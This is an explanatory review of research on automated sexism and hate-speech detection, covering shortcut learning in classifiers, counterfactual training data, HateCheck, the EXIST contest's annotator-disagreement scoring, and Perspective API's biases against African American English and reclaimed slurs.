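The classifier flags both sentences as sexist and gives the harmless one a slightly higher score. A large positive weight for "smart" would separate them, but it would also push "she's a smart girl" towards the sexist label. The insult depends on the combination of words, which a sum of separate weights can't represent. BERT can represent it because it processes each word in the context of the others. But if gendered words are enough to classify most of the training data correctly, training does little to make BERT learn anything subtler.

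Samory and colleagues tested this by replacing all the non-sexist messages in their test sets with edited ones. A logistic regression trained on the older Twitter data scored about 0.90 on the ordinary test set and below 0.70 on the edited one. The sexist half of the test was the same in kind, so the drop must have come mainly from the classifier flagging harmless edited messages. BERT and a second neural network also did much worse on edited messages when trained only on ordinary ones.

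### What training on edited messages gained and cost

To remedy this, Samory and colleagues also trained the classifiers on edited messages, which replaced half of the non-sexist training examples so that the training set stayed the same size. The classifiers then performed better on edited messages and no worse on ordinary ones. On the statements from psychological scales, which are written very differently from tweets, BERT's best score rose only from 0.60 to 0.63.

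Later work with the same edited messages found a clearer trade-off. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) found that edited training data raised BERT's macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.66 on tweets from a dataset it had not trained on, but lowered its score on familiar data from 0.84 to 0.81. A model that relies less on shortcuts should show this pattern, because it loses clues that worked only on the familiar data.

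Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) report in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* that adding edited messages to BERT's training data helped it catch more sexism in new tweets that mention gender, but also produced more false alarms. The share of sexist tweets it missed fell from 64% to 33%, while its false-positive rate rose from 16% to 37%. At these rates, if 1% of 100,000 posts that mention gender were sexist, BERT would catch 670 sexist posts instead of 360, but would wrongly flag about 37,000 acceptable posts instead of about 16,000.

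The way people edited the messages probably explains much of this. About 79% of the edits changed a gendered word, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". Because only that word differs, the pair teaches a model to judge by the gendered word. The weights in Samory and colleagues' logistic regression fit this explanation. After training on edited messages, "women" became one of the five words that counted most towards the sexist label, and "people", "kid" and "person" were the three that counted most against it. The model no longer relied on the name of the woman on television, but it relied more on gendered words, as the gendered-word program did.

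Edits that keep "women" but change the claim, such as replacing "smart" with "tall", should better train a classifier to respond to the claim rather than the word. The 2022 study found that mixing different kinds of edits reduced false positives, although the 2021 study had found that edits to gendered words improved overall scores on new sexism data the most.

Writing edits by hand is slow, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, had language models do it. When two of the researchers checked samples, 14% of ChatGPT's edits had failed to remove the sexism. Two older models did far worse. One of these changed a claim that men are more willing than women to take risks to say that men are less willing, which is still a stereotype. Human edits were better training data than any one model's, though for sexism a mixture of human and machine edits worked best on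 new data.

### Replacing "women" with "men"

*Explainable AI Discloses Gender Bias in Sexism Detection Algorithm* (2025) tested whether a classifier would still flag sexist sentences when their target changed from women to men. The researchers trained RoBERTa on EDOS and wrote 20 sexist sentences about women, such as "women aren't good drivers", and 69 non-sexist ones. The model flagged all 20 sexist sentences and seven of the others. When the researchers replaced "women" with "men", it flagged only one of the 20. They also used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a decision, on an insult aimed at women in general. "Women" contributed more than any other word, including the insult itself.

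The paper calls this gender bias and attributes it to the shortage of examples about men in the training data. But the EDOS definition covers only abuse of women, so "men aren't good drivers" is not sexist under it, however unfair, and the model was right not to flag it.

Failing to flag the sentence about men is a fault if a platform uses the model to enforce a rule that protects everyone, such as Reddit's ban on hate based on gender. The sentence would count as a stereotype under Samory and colleagues' codebook, so a model built to apply that codebook should flag it. A platform whose rule protects everyone would need training data labelled to match that rule, because higher accuracy on EDOS would not help.

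The experiment also can't show whether the model recognises sexism against women. A perfect detector of such sexism would flag the 20 original sentences and none of the swapped ones, but so would a program that only looked for the word "women". Telling the two apart requires harmless sentences that contain the word, such as "women aren't bad drivers".

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) borrows functional testing from software engineering, where testers check each thing a program should do separately instead of computing one overall score. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They produced 3,728 short sentences in 29 tests, of which 18 cover kinds of hate, such as threats, and 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate. Most sentences come from templates such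 as "I hate [group]", filled in with women and six other groups.

They tested two versions of BERT, each fine-tuned on a different set of tweets, and two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja. These are the shares of sentences that each system labelled correctly in late 2020 and early 2021, for all groups together:

| Test | Example | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
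|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expressed hatred | "I hate women" | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Negated hate | "No woman deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | An objection to a quoted insult | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling women disgusting" | 29% | 30% | 18% | 79% |
| Positive statements | "I love women" | 22% | 53% | 54% | 100% |
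| Harmless profanity | Swearing about a bad day | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

SiftNinja did well on the harmless sentences only because it flagged few sentences of any kind. The other three systems labelled most negated hate and most counterspeech as hateful. The best EDOS systems made the same error on some complaints about sexism. "No woman deserves to die" contains a word for a group and a word about death, and the systems evidently gave too little weight to the "no".

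The three systems could tell harmless swearing from hateful swearing, but this does not show that they recognise more than vocabulary, because typical sentences in the harmless test mention no group. A model that flags a sentence only when a group and a hostile word occur together would pass this test but fail the ones on negation and counterspeech.

Röttger and colleagues broke down the overall results by group, but not the results of each test. The BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets correctly classified only 35% of the 421 template sentences about women, or about 147, against 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. Even if all 147 were hateful sentences, the model would still have missed about 178 of the 325 hateful ones, or 55%. The other BERT model was right on 52% of the sentences about women, while Perspective scored about 80% for every group. The two BERT models have the same architecture,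 so the difference between them points to their training data.

Results on HateCheck also show that training on edited messages can make a classifier flag more harmless sentences. Sen and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on HateCheck's sentences about women. With edited training data, the share of sexist sentences that BERT missed fell from 57% to 41%, but the share of harmless sentences that it flagged rose from 32% to 49%.

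A good score on HateCheck would still be little evidence that a classifier can detect implicit sexism. None of the 29 tests covers a sentence like the one about delicate flowers. HateCheck leaves out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and it suggests that later tests add stereotypes specific to women.

### Newer language models on the same tests

Language models can now label posts from instructions, without training on labelled examples, but smaller ones have made some of the same mistakes as earlier classifiers. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran HateCheck on three small open models. The best of them, Llama-3 with eight billion parameters, misclassified 94% of a set of counterspeech sentences. The error rate of another, Mistral, on misleading harmless sentences fell from 35% to 23% when its instructions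 explained that offensive content isn't always hateful.

Models from 2026 do much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four from Chinese developers in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 95% and 97%. By the same measure, Perspective scored 69% in 2020 and the two BERT models scored about 56%. MiniMax had the lowest score of the four but still correctly labelled 84% of the counterspeech that quotes hate. It sometimes flagged a sentence even when its output identified the insult as a quotation.

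Some of this improvement may come from models having been trained on the test, which has been public since 2020. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues raised the same worry about ChatGPT in 2023, when it did well on HateCheck and other older datasets but poorly on EDOS, which was then new.

Memorisation wouldn't explain why two of the models did worse on hate against women. Wang and Song compared sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. GLM's gap was 1.6 points, and MiniMax had no clear one.

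The models also gave a brief reason for each label. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. In 30 templates, it detected versions about other groups but missed the one about women, and in 22 of those its reasons differed in this way. The stated reasons may not reflect how the model produced its labels, but the labels themselves differed when only the name of the group changed.

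The older shortcut of treating the word "women" as a sign of sexism makes a classifier flag too many harmless sentences. Hy4 tended to make almost the opposite mistake, treating hostility towards women as a private quarrel. Because some quarrels with women are private, a moderator who saw only Hy4's explanation might well accept it.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, changes small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4 cited this omission when it missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught.

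## When people disagree about what is sexist: the EXIST campaign

EDOS gives each post one official label, even when its annotators disagreed. EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks), a yearly contest in English and Spanish, keeps every annotator's answer and tests whether a system can predict how those answers are divided.

The campaign started in 2021 with text alone. According to *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025), the organisers began keeping all the annotators' answers in 2023. They added memes in 2024 and TikTok videos in 2025, then dropped tweets in 2026. EXIST's website lists 122 teams and 1,306 sets of predictions for 2026, up from 114 and 873 the year before.

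### What EXIST counts as sexist

EXIST's definition of sexism is wider than that of EDOS because it covers tweets that describe a sexist situation or criticise sexist behaviour, as well as tweets that are sexist themselves. In one example, a woman writes that she dozed off on the subway and woke to find that the man beside her had his hand on her leg. EXIST labels her tweet sexist because of what it reports.

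A platform that removed everything with this label would therefore delete women's accounts of harassment. The second task separates out these posts by classifying the author's intention. A "direct" message is sexist or encourages sexism, a "reported" one recounts something that happened to a woman, and a "judgemental" one condemns sexism. Memes and videos can only be labelled direct or judgemental.

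The third task sorts sexist posts into five types: attacks on feminism or denial of inequality, stereotypes and claims of male superiority, objectification, sexual violence, and other hatred of or violence towards women. A post can belong to several types, so a system doesn't have to choose between labelling it an insult and labelling it a stereotype, as it would in EDOS.

The organisers gathered more than eight million tweets by searching for expressions that people use to belittle women, along with more neutral ones. They kept 10,034, with no more than one per author. The training tweets date from September 2021 to February 2022 and the test tweets from August and September 2022, so a system can't rely entirely on topics from the training period.

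### Six answers for every tweet

The organisers chose six people of varying gender and age to label each tweet. The data divide annotators into men and women and into three age bands (18–22, 23–45, and 46 and over), which makes six groups, so each tweet could have one annotator from each. Eight trained students labelled the videos in pairs of one man and one woman.

The organisers turn these answers into two kinds of label. The soft label is the share of annotators who chose an answer, so a tweet that four of six call sexist has a soft label of 0.67. The hard label is the majority answer, which needs at least four of the six votes. The organisers drop tied tweets from the hard scoring.

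Suppose all three women call a tweet sexist and all three men disagree. The balanced panel makes this split between the sexes visible, but the tweet is excluded from the hard scoring. The soft scoring keeps it with a target of 0.5, the same as for a tweet that splits opinion within each sex. Only a model that predicts each annotator's answer separately could learn who disagreed.

### Scoring a prediction against a split vote

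Cross-entropy is a standard way to compare a predicted probability with a soft label. If *t* is the share of annotators who said "sexist" and *p* is the system's prediction, then

cross-entropy = −[*t* ln *p* + (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Lower scores are better. For the tweet that four of six annotators labelled sexist, a prediction of 0.95 scores 1.03, while a prediction of 0.67 scores 0.64, the lowest possible value for this tweet. Hard scoring treats the two predictions as equal because both produce the same majority answer. The penalty for 0.95 is larger because that prediction gives a probability of only 0.05 to "not sexist", the label the other two annotators chose.

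| Annotators who said "sexist" | Cross-entropy of predicting 0.67 | Cross-entropy of predicting 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.75 | 1.52 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, a system that hedges by predicting 0.67 for every tweet does well on contested tweets but badly on obvious ones.

EXIST reports cross-entropy for detection and intention but ranks teams by the Information Contrast Measure (ICM). ICM assigns more information to rarer labels. If half the test posts are sexist, each label carries one bit. The score for a post is twice the information in the prediction, plus twice the information in the correct label, minus three times the information in the two combined. A correct prediction then scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, while a wrong one scores 2 + 2 − 6 = −2 because two different labels together carry two bits. The soft version also accounts for how many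 annotators chose each label.

The organisers then rescale the total so that a perfect system scores 1 and one that assigns no labels scores 0. A score of 0.67 doesn't mean the system got 67% of the posts right.

### The winners in 2025 and 2026

These are some of the best rescaled scores from the two latest editions:

| Task | Scoring | Team | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in tweets, 2025 | Hard | Mario | 0.841 |
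| Detection in tweets, 2025 | Soft | GrootWatch | 0.670 |
| Intention in tweets, 2025 | Hard | Mario | 0.662 |
| Intention in tweets, 2025 | Soft | GrootWatch | 0.465 |
| Type in memes, 2026 | Soft | AI Wizards | 0.347 |

Mario adapted Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, by training a small set of extra parameters for each of the three tasks. The adapted model's F1 for the sexist class was 0.817, but its macro-F1 for classifying intention was only 0.569, too low to reliably separate women's complaints about sexism from the sexism itself.

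GrootWatch used a BERT model with a separate output for each task and gave it information about the context of each tweet. It won the soft scoring on detection, but its best entry came 15th in the hard scoring. In 2023, the winner of the hard scoring came no higher than 14th in the soft. The ranks exaggerate the difference, since GrootWatch's F1 in 2025 was only about four points below Mario's. The soft ranking also depends on the measure used, as the entry that came fifth had a better cross-entropy than the winner, 0.78 against 0.89.

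In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) describe the system that won the soft scoring for types of sexism in memes. They used an unmodified Google model to turn each meme's picture and text into 768 numbers. A much smaller network then estimated the probability that annotators would call the meme sexist and, if so, the probability of each type. The final prediction for each type is the product of these two probabilities. For example, a hypothetical meme with a 0.6 probability of being sexist and a 0.5 probability of stereotyping if it is sexist gets 0.30 for stereotyping.

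The team trained the network directly on the annotators' vote shares. In the soft scoring, the system came fourth for both detection, with a score of 0.537, and intention. In the hard scoring, it came 14th for detection, 12th for intention and 8th for type, though the team had not tuned its thresholds for hard scoring.

The 2026 organisers also recorded people's eye movements, heart rate and brain activity as they looked at the memes and videos, to try to capture reactions that a yes-or-no answer misses. Fasulo and colleagues tested the brain recordings from 15,477 viewing sessions, found no difference between memes labelled sexist and the others, and left the recordings out of their system. Their test could detect only simple, linear differences, and they did not test eye movements or heart rate.

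### How much depends on who is answering

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, asked how much annotators' backgrounds explain their answers to the EXIST tweets. The full data include 725 annotators from 45 countries. The researchers fitted a regression that estimates the effect of each demographic trait while allowing for differences in how likely each tweet is to be labelled "sexist" and how likely each annotator is to use that label.

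Gender and age, the two traits that EXIST balances, had no statistically significant effect, but some other traits did. With everything else equal, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 0.63 times as high for annotators who had only finished high school as for those with a bachelor's degree, and 0.06 times as high for annotators living in Africa as for those living in Europe.

These estimates can mislead when read separately. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of calling a tweet sexist, which the paper links to their experience of discrimination. But for a Black annotator living in Africa, this estimate must be multiplied by the 0.06 for living in Africa, which gives about 0.3. The model therefore predicts that this person would call fewer tweets sexist than a white European would.

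Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that demographics account for 8% of the variation in labels, but their own figures don't support that number. The regression divides the variation as follows, where the last row is a constant (π²/3) that every model of this kind includes for chance:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 79% |
| Individual annotator | 5.54 | 13% |
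| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Chance | 3.29 | 8% |

The 8% is the share due to chance. The model estimates the effects of demographic traits separately, so they aren't in this sum, and their true share could be smaller or larger. The table supports the paper's broader conclusion that the content of a tweet matters far more than who reads it, but the size of that gap depends on the tweets. A dataset that contains both blatant abuse and harmless chat will always show a large effect of content, and annotators' differences should matter more among borderline posts.

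Consistent with this reading, Tahaei and Bergler (2024) found that giving a BERT-based model demographic information about the annotators improved its detection of sexism on EXIST data. In *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification*, Tahaei and Bergler (2025) built a model to predict each annotator's answer, and its gains were largest where annotators disagreed a lot.

Annotators' attitudes may tell us more about how they label sexism than their demographics do. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) reports that annotators who scored higher on authoritarianism labelled more items sexist, while those who scored higher on social dominance (a preference for some groups to rank above others) or on hostility to women's demands for equality labelled fewer. Balancing a panel by gender and age would not ensure a balance of these attitudes.

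Language models aren't an easy substitute for a varied panel. Mohammadi and colleagues told four older models, including GPT-4o, to answer as a person of a given gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of six percentage points to a gain of two. The researchers combined six outputs per tweet by majority vote, so the experiment shows little about whether a model can imitate a particular group. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025) found that each model tested agreed most with one age group of annotators, so a platform that relies on a single model may adopt that group's view without meaning to.

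### One decision per post

The best case for keeping every annotator's label comes from a study of Arabic. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the dialect label each one. They disagreed on 34% of the comments. Carelessness probably wasn't the reason, because every annotator got at least 95% of the hidden check questions right. Yet one Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55%.

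The main models in the study misclassified 9–23% of comments when the annotators were unanimous and 30–45% when they disagreed. On a comment with a two-to-one vote, though, an annotator picked at random also disagrees with the majority a third of the time. Many of these "errors" therefore match one annotator's label. Among the misclassified comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga examined, 19 insulted women in general, yet most of the annotators had considered them acceptable. One of the three annotators had called 14 of them sexist, a judgment that is lost when a developer trains a model on the majority labels alone.

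A platform still has to keep or remove each comment, and a soft label doesn't determine how many annotators must object before a comment is removed. In the Arabic data, removing only what all three annotators called sexist would take down 24% of comments. Requiring two votes would take down 42%, and requiring one would take down 58%. These shares are high because the researchers deliberately selected comments likely to be sexist. Choosing the threshold is a policy decision that the platform still has to make if it trains its classifier on soft labels. In this study, training on soft labels left macro-F1 about the same. It usually moved predictions closer to the annotators' vote on contested comments and further from it on unanimous ones.

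A platform could respond to disagreement by removing posts that nearly everyone finds sexist, and showing contested ones to fewer people or putting a warning on them. This would work as long as nobody mistakes the share of votes for a measure of how bad a post is. All six annotators might agree that a mild joke about women drivers is sexist, while only four see the threat in a veiled remark about following a woman home. The joke would score 1.0 and the threat 0.67. EXIST annotators label whether a post is sexist and what type of sexism it contains, but not how serious it is. Measuring severity would require annotators to rate it directly, and they would probably disagree about that as well.

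Another option is to send contested posts to human moderators. This requires a system that can tell which posts people will disagree about, and none of the models that Bazaid and Zubiaga tested could do so reliably. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model rated the contested one as more uncertain 67% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and a simple model based on word frequencies scored about 60%. One model marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested when only 25% were.

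Even if the right posts reached the queue, the outcome would depend on which moderators reviewed them. If two-thirds of a platform's moderators would call a post sexist, a single moderator would remove it 67% of the time and a majority vote of three would remove it 74% of the time. The vote is only slightly more consistent and takes three times as many reviews. Detailed guidelines would probably help more, since they produced much higher agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but moderators who see a post differently would have to set aside their own judgment.

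Reviewing only contested posts would also miss mistakes on posts that people agree about. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, had the best macro-F1 in the Arabic study but flagged too many comments. It flagged 89 that the majority of annotators and both specially trained models classified as acceptable. Of these, 35 gave religious advice on how women should dress or behave, such as a reminder to a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 "not sexist". Some readers elsewhere would call these comments sexist, but because the annotators agreed on those 23, a review of contested posts would not have sent them to a moderator.

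## Perspective: a general toxicity score and whom it misjudges

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores how toxic a comment is. A website sends it the text, receives a number between 0 and 1, and decides what to do with the comment. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017. By 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb had built it into their comment systems, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). Perspective closes on 31 December 2026.

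Jigsaw did not design Perspective to detect sexism. A site that uses it for that purpose will tend to leave up politely worded sexism and flag angry replies to it.

### What the score measures

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the discussion. Jigsaw trained its early models on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters labelled each comment as toxic or not, and the models learned to predict these labels from the text. Perspective now covers 18 languages and returns separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

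The definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either reason. Swearing could therefore count as toxic even if it would drive nobody away.

The score is meant to estimate how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. But Jigsaw set the scale using a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and the share on most sites is far lower. Suppose nine out of ten comments scoring 0.9 in that collection are toxic. On a site where only 1% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with that score is toxic fall by a factor of 99, from 9 to 1 to 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%. Jigsaw advises sites to keep a person involved instead of removing comments automatically.

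### Polite sexism and angry replies

Suppose someone posts the sentence about delicate flowers and a woman replies, "What patronising crap." Her reply is ruder, so a good measure of toxicity should give it the higher score. That suits a newspaper that wants polite comments, but not a platform that wants to remove sexism. Perspective also scores her reply without the post she is answering, so it can't take into account that she is objecting to an insult.

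*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. It used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences, many of which demean a group without using slurs. Civil Comments, published by Jigsaw, contains longer comments by real people, with more explicit hate.

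| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hate missed | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 3% |
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 33% or 54% | 6% | 26% | 17% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| Google Cloud | 36% | 39% | 2% | 58% |

The paper gives 33% for OpenAI's misses on ToxiGen, but the accuracy it reports for the same test implies about 54%.

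Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, more than any other service, but it also raised the fewest false alarms. If 1% of a site's comments were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, Amazon's service would catch about twice as many hateful comments as Perspective, but about 6% of its flags would be correct, compared with 17% of Perspective's.

The high miss rate is partly due to where the threshold was set. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence picked at random from ToxiGen, Perspective scores the hateful one higher 83% of the time, second only to OpenAI's 87%. A lower threshold would catch more hate but also flag more harmless sentences. On a similar measure, Perspective did better on sentences about women (90%) than on those about any of the other seven groups.

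These results are encouraging, but they don't separate benevolent sexism from harsher stereotypes. The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to Perspective's mistakes, and found that "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" were among the words most responsible for it missing hateful sentences in ToxiGen. "Cherished" may well have the same effect in the flower sentence.

The best evidence on replies comes from HateCheck, where Perspective wrongly flagged more than 80% of the counterspeech in 2020, though the rate for real replies could differ. In Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 audit, two of the researchers read a sample of the harmless texts that each service had flagged. Counterspeech made up 9% of Perspective's false alarms in the sample, and texts involving slurs made up 23%. The problem had therefore not gone away, but these shares don't measure how often Perspective flags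 an angry reply.

### Words that name a group

Early versions of Jigsaw's model gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments but in only 0.5% of all comments.

These figures make it possible to estimate how many of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, then

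share of "gay" comments that were toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58

The same calculation for other words gives these rough estimates:

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of its comments that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
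| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

People on the talk pages often used "gay" in abusive comments and seldom elsewhere, so the model was usually right when it treated the word as a sign of toxicity. "Feminist" was no more common in toxic comments than in others, so penalising it would not have helped the model in the same way.

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They assumed that these passages were harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 checked were. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share down to the overall share, treating short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short.

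They then tested the model on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am [group]" and "I hate all [group]". For each group word, they measured how far its false-positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up these gaps. The total fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages raised it slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. The model still detected toxic comments in general about as well as before. But most of the unevenness remained, and the method only helps with words that someone has put on the list.

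By 2024, this kind of error had become less of a problem for Perspective. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 6% of its false alarms in the *Lost in Moderation* sample, compared with 15–27% for the other services. When the study swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, words for LGBTQ people still tended to raise every service's scores, while words for women made comparatively little difference.

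### African American English

Rebalancing the data doesn't help if the labels are biased. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a later Jigsaw paper, lists raters' prejudices as one possible source of bias, along with who comments on a site and how researchers select comments for labelling.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied how raters and classifiers treat African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. They compared Perspective's toxicity scores for pairs of phrases with much the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which is inoffensive in the dialect, scored 95%.

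For their main experiment, they trained a classifier on each of two widely used Twitter datasets. They identified each tweet's dialect with a program that looks for words associated with that dialect. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% for white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled tweets as abusive at rates of 26% and 4.5%, respectively. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports evidence of racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

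Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first of Sap and colleagues' classifiers was right on 94% of the tweets in African American English and 88% of those in white-aligned English. It flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, so it could be 94% accurate on that dialect only if few of the tweets were inoffensive. Inoffensive tweets can have made up no more than about 12% of the total in that dialect, because the raters had labelled almost all the rest offensive.

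The 46% figure often quoted in discussions of Perspective describes a different classifier. When Sap and colleagues ran Perspective on the two datasets in December 2018, its scores correlated with use of the dialect at 0.31 and 0.45. On random tweets from a general collection, the correlation was only 0.06. The bias was therefore weak across ordinary tweets, but it could be large when a phrase in the dialect contained a word that Perspective treated as profanity, as in the pair of phrases about seeing someone yesterday.

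Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on an older dataset with labels for sexism. On tweets from the general collection, it gave those in African American English an average 17.5% probability of being sexist, against 8.2% for those in white-aligned English. The gap was smaller between users who had stated their own race, at 10.0% for Black users and 8.4% for white users. Two users had written 70% of the sexist tweets in the training data, so the classifier may have learned their habits as much as it learned about sexism. The researchers advise caution for this reason.

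The team tested one remedy by asking crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw an estimate of its dialect, and a third read that the author was probably of a particular race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| What raters saw | Offensive to me | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
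| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. But the instructions for the second and third groups also explained that certain words are harmless in African American English, so the experiment partly measured whether people followed instructions. About three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels would reduce a classifier's false alarms.

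*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, 2020) changed the classifier instead of the raters, training it to detect toxic text while discouraging it from using clues to the dialect. This substantially reduced false positives. Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging" attributes to Perspective, which score qualities such as reasoning and compassion so that sites can promote good comments. These scores don't correct the toxicity score, so a site that removes comments above a toxicity threshold would still make the same mistakes.

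### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups use insults about themselves as signs of pride or affection. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. It rated many of their accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag performers often trade mock insults, which the researchers describe as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. A white nationalist's argument for racial separation can get a low score if its language is measured, as the flower sentence might.

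Many platforms are now replacing tools like Perspective with language models that follow a written policy, so Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether these models handle reclaimed slurs any better. Each of the 300 posts contained one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay men or women ("bitch"). At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The study compared four general language models and four built for moderation with Perspective.

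None of the systems agreed well with the community's majority judgment. Across all three slurs, kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the one against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance. Perspective was among the weakest, but a newer system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to their instructions.

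The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The human annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the models' basic instructions left this out. The longer instructions included it and defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". They improved the results of two general models and OpenAI's moderation model but worsened those of two other general models. Google's ShieldGemma also improved when its instructions included a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. Its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more likely to miss real abuse.

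The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Words from the definition of reclaimed use appeared in the explanations for both labels.

Several of the models in this audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old by November 2026, and WildGuard was built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The newer models that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck in September 2026 did much better than Perspective had in 2020, including on counterspeech. A model can often recognise counterspeech from the text, because the writer quotes an insult and objects to it. But whether a reclaimed slur is hateful may depend on who is speaking, and even a better model can't determine that if the text doesn't show it.

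Studies of hate speech detection often leave out the tests that would reveal such problems. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 36% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and 30% fully addressed implicit hate. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness.

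### Research that depended on a closed model

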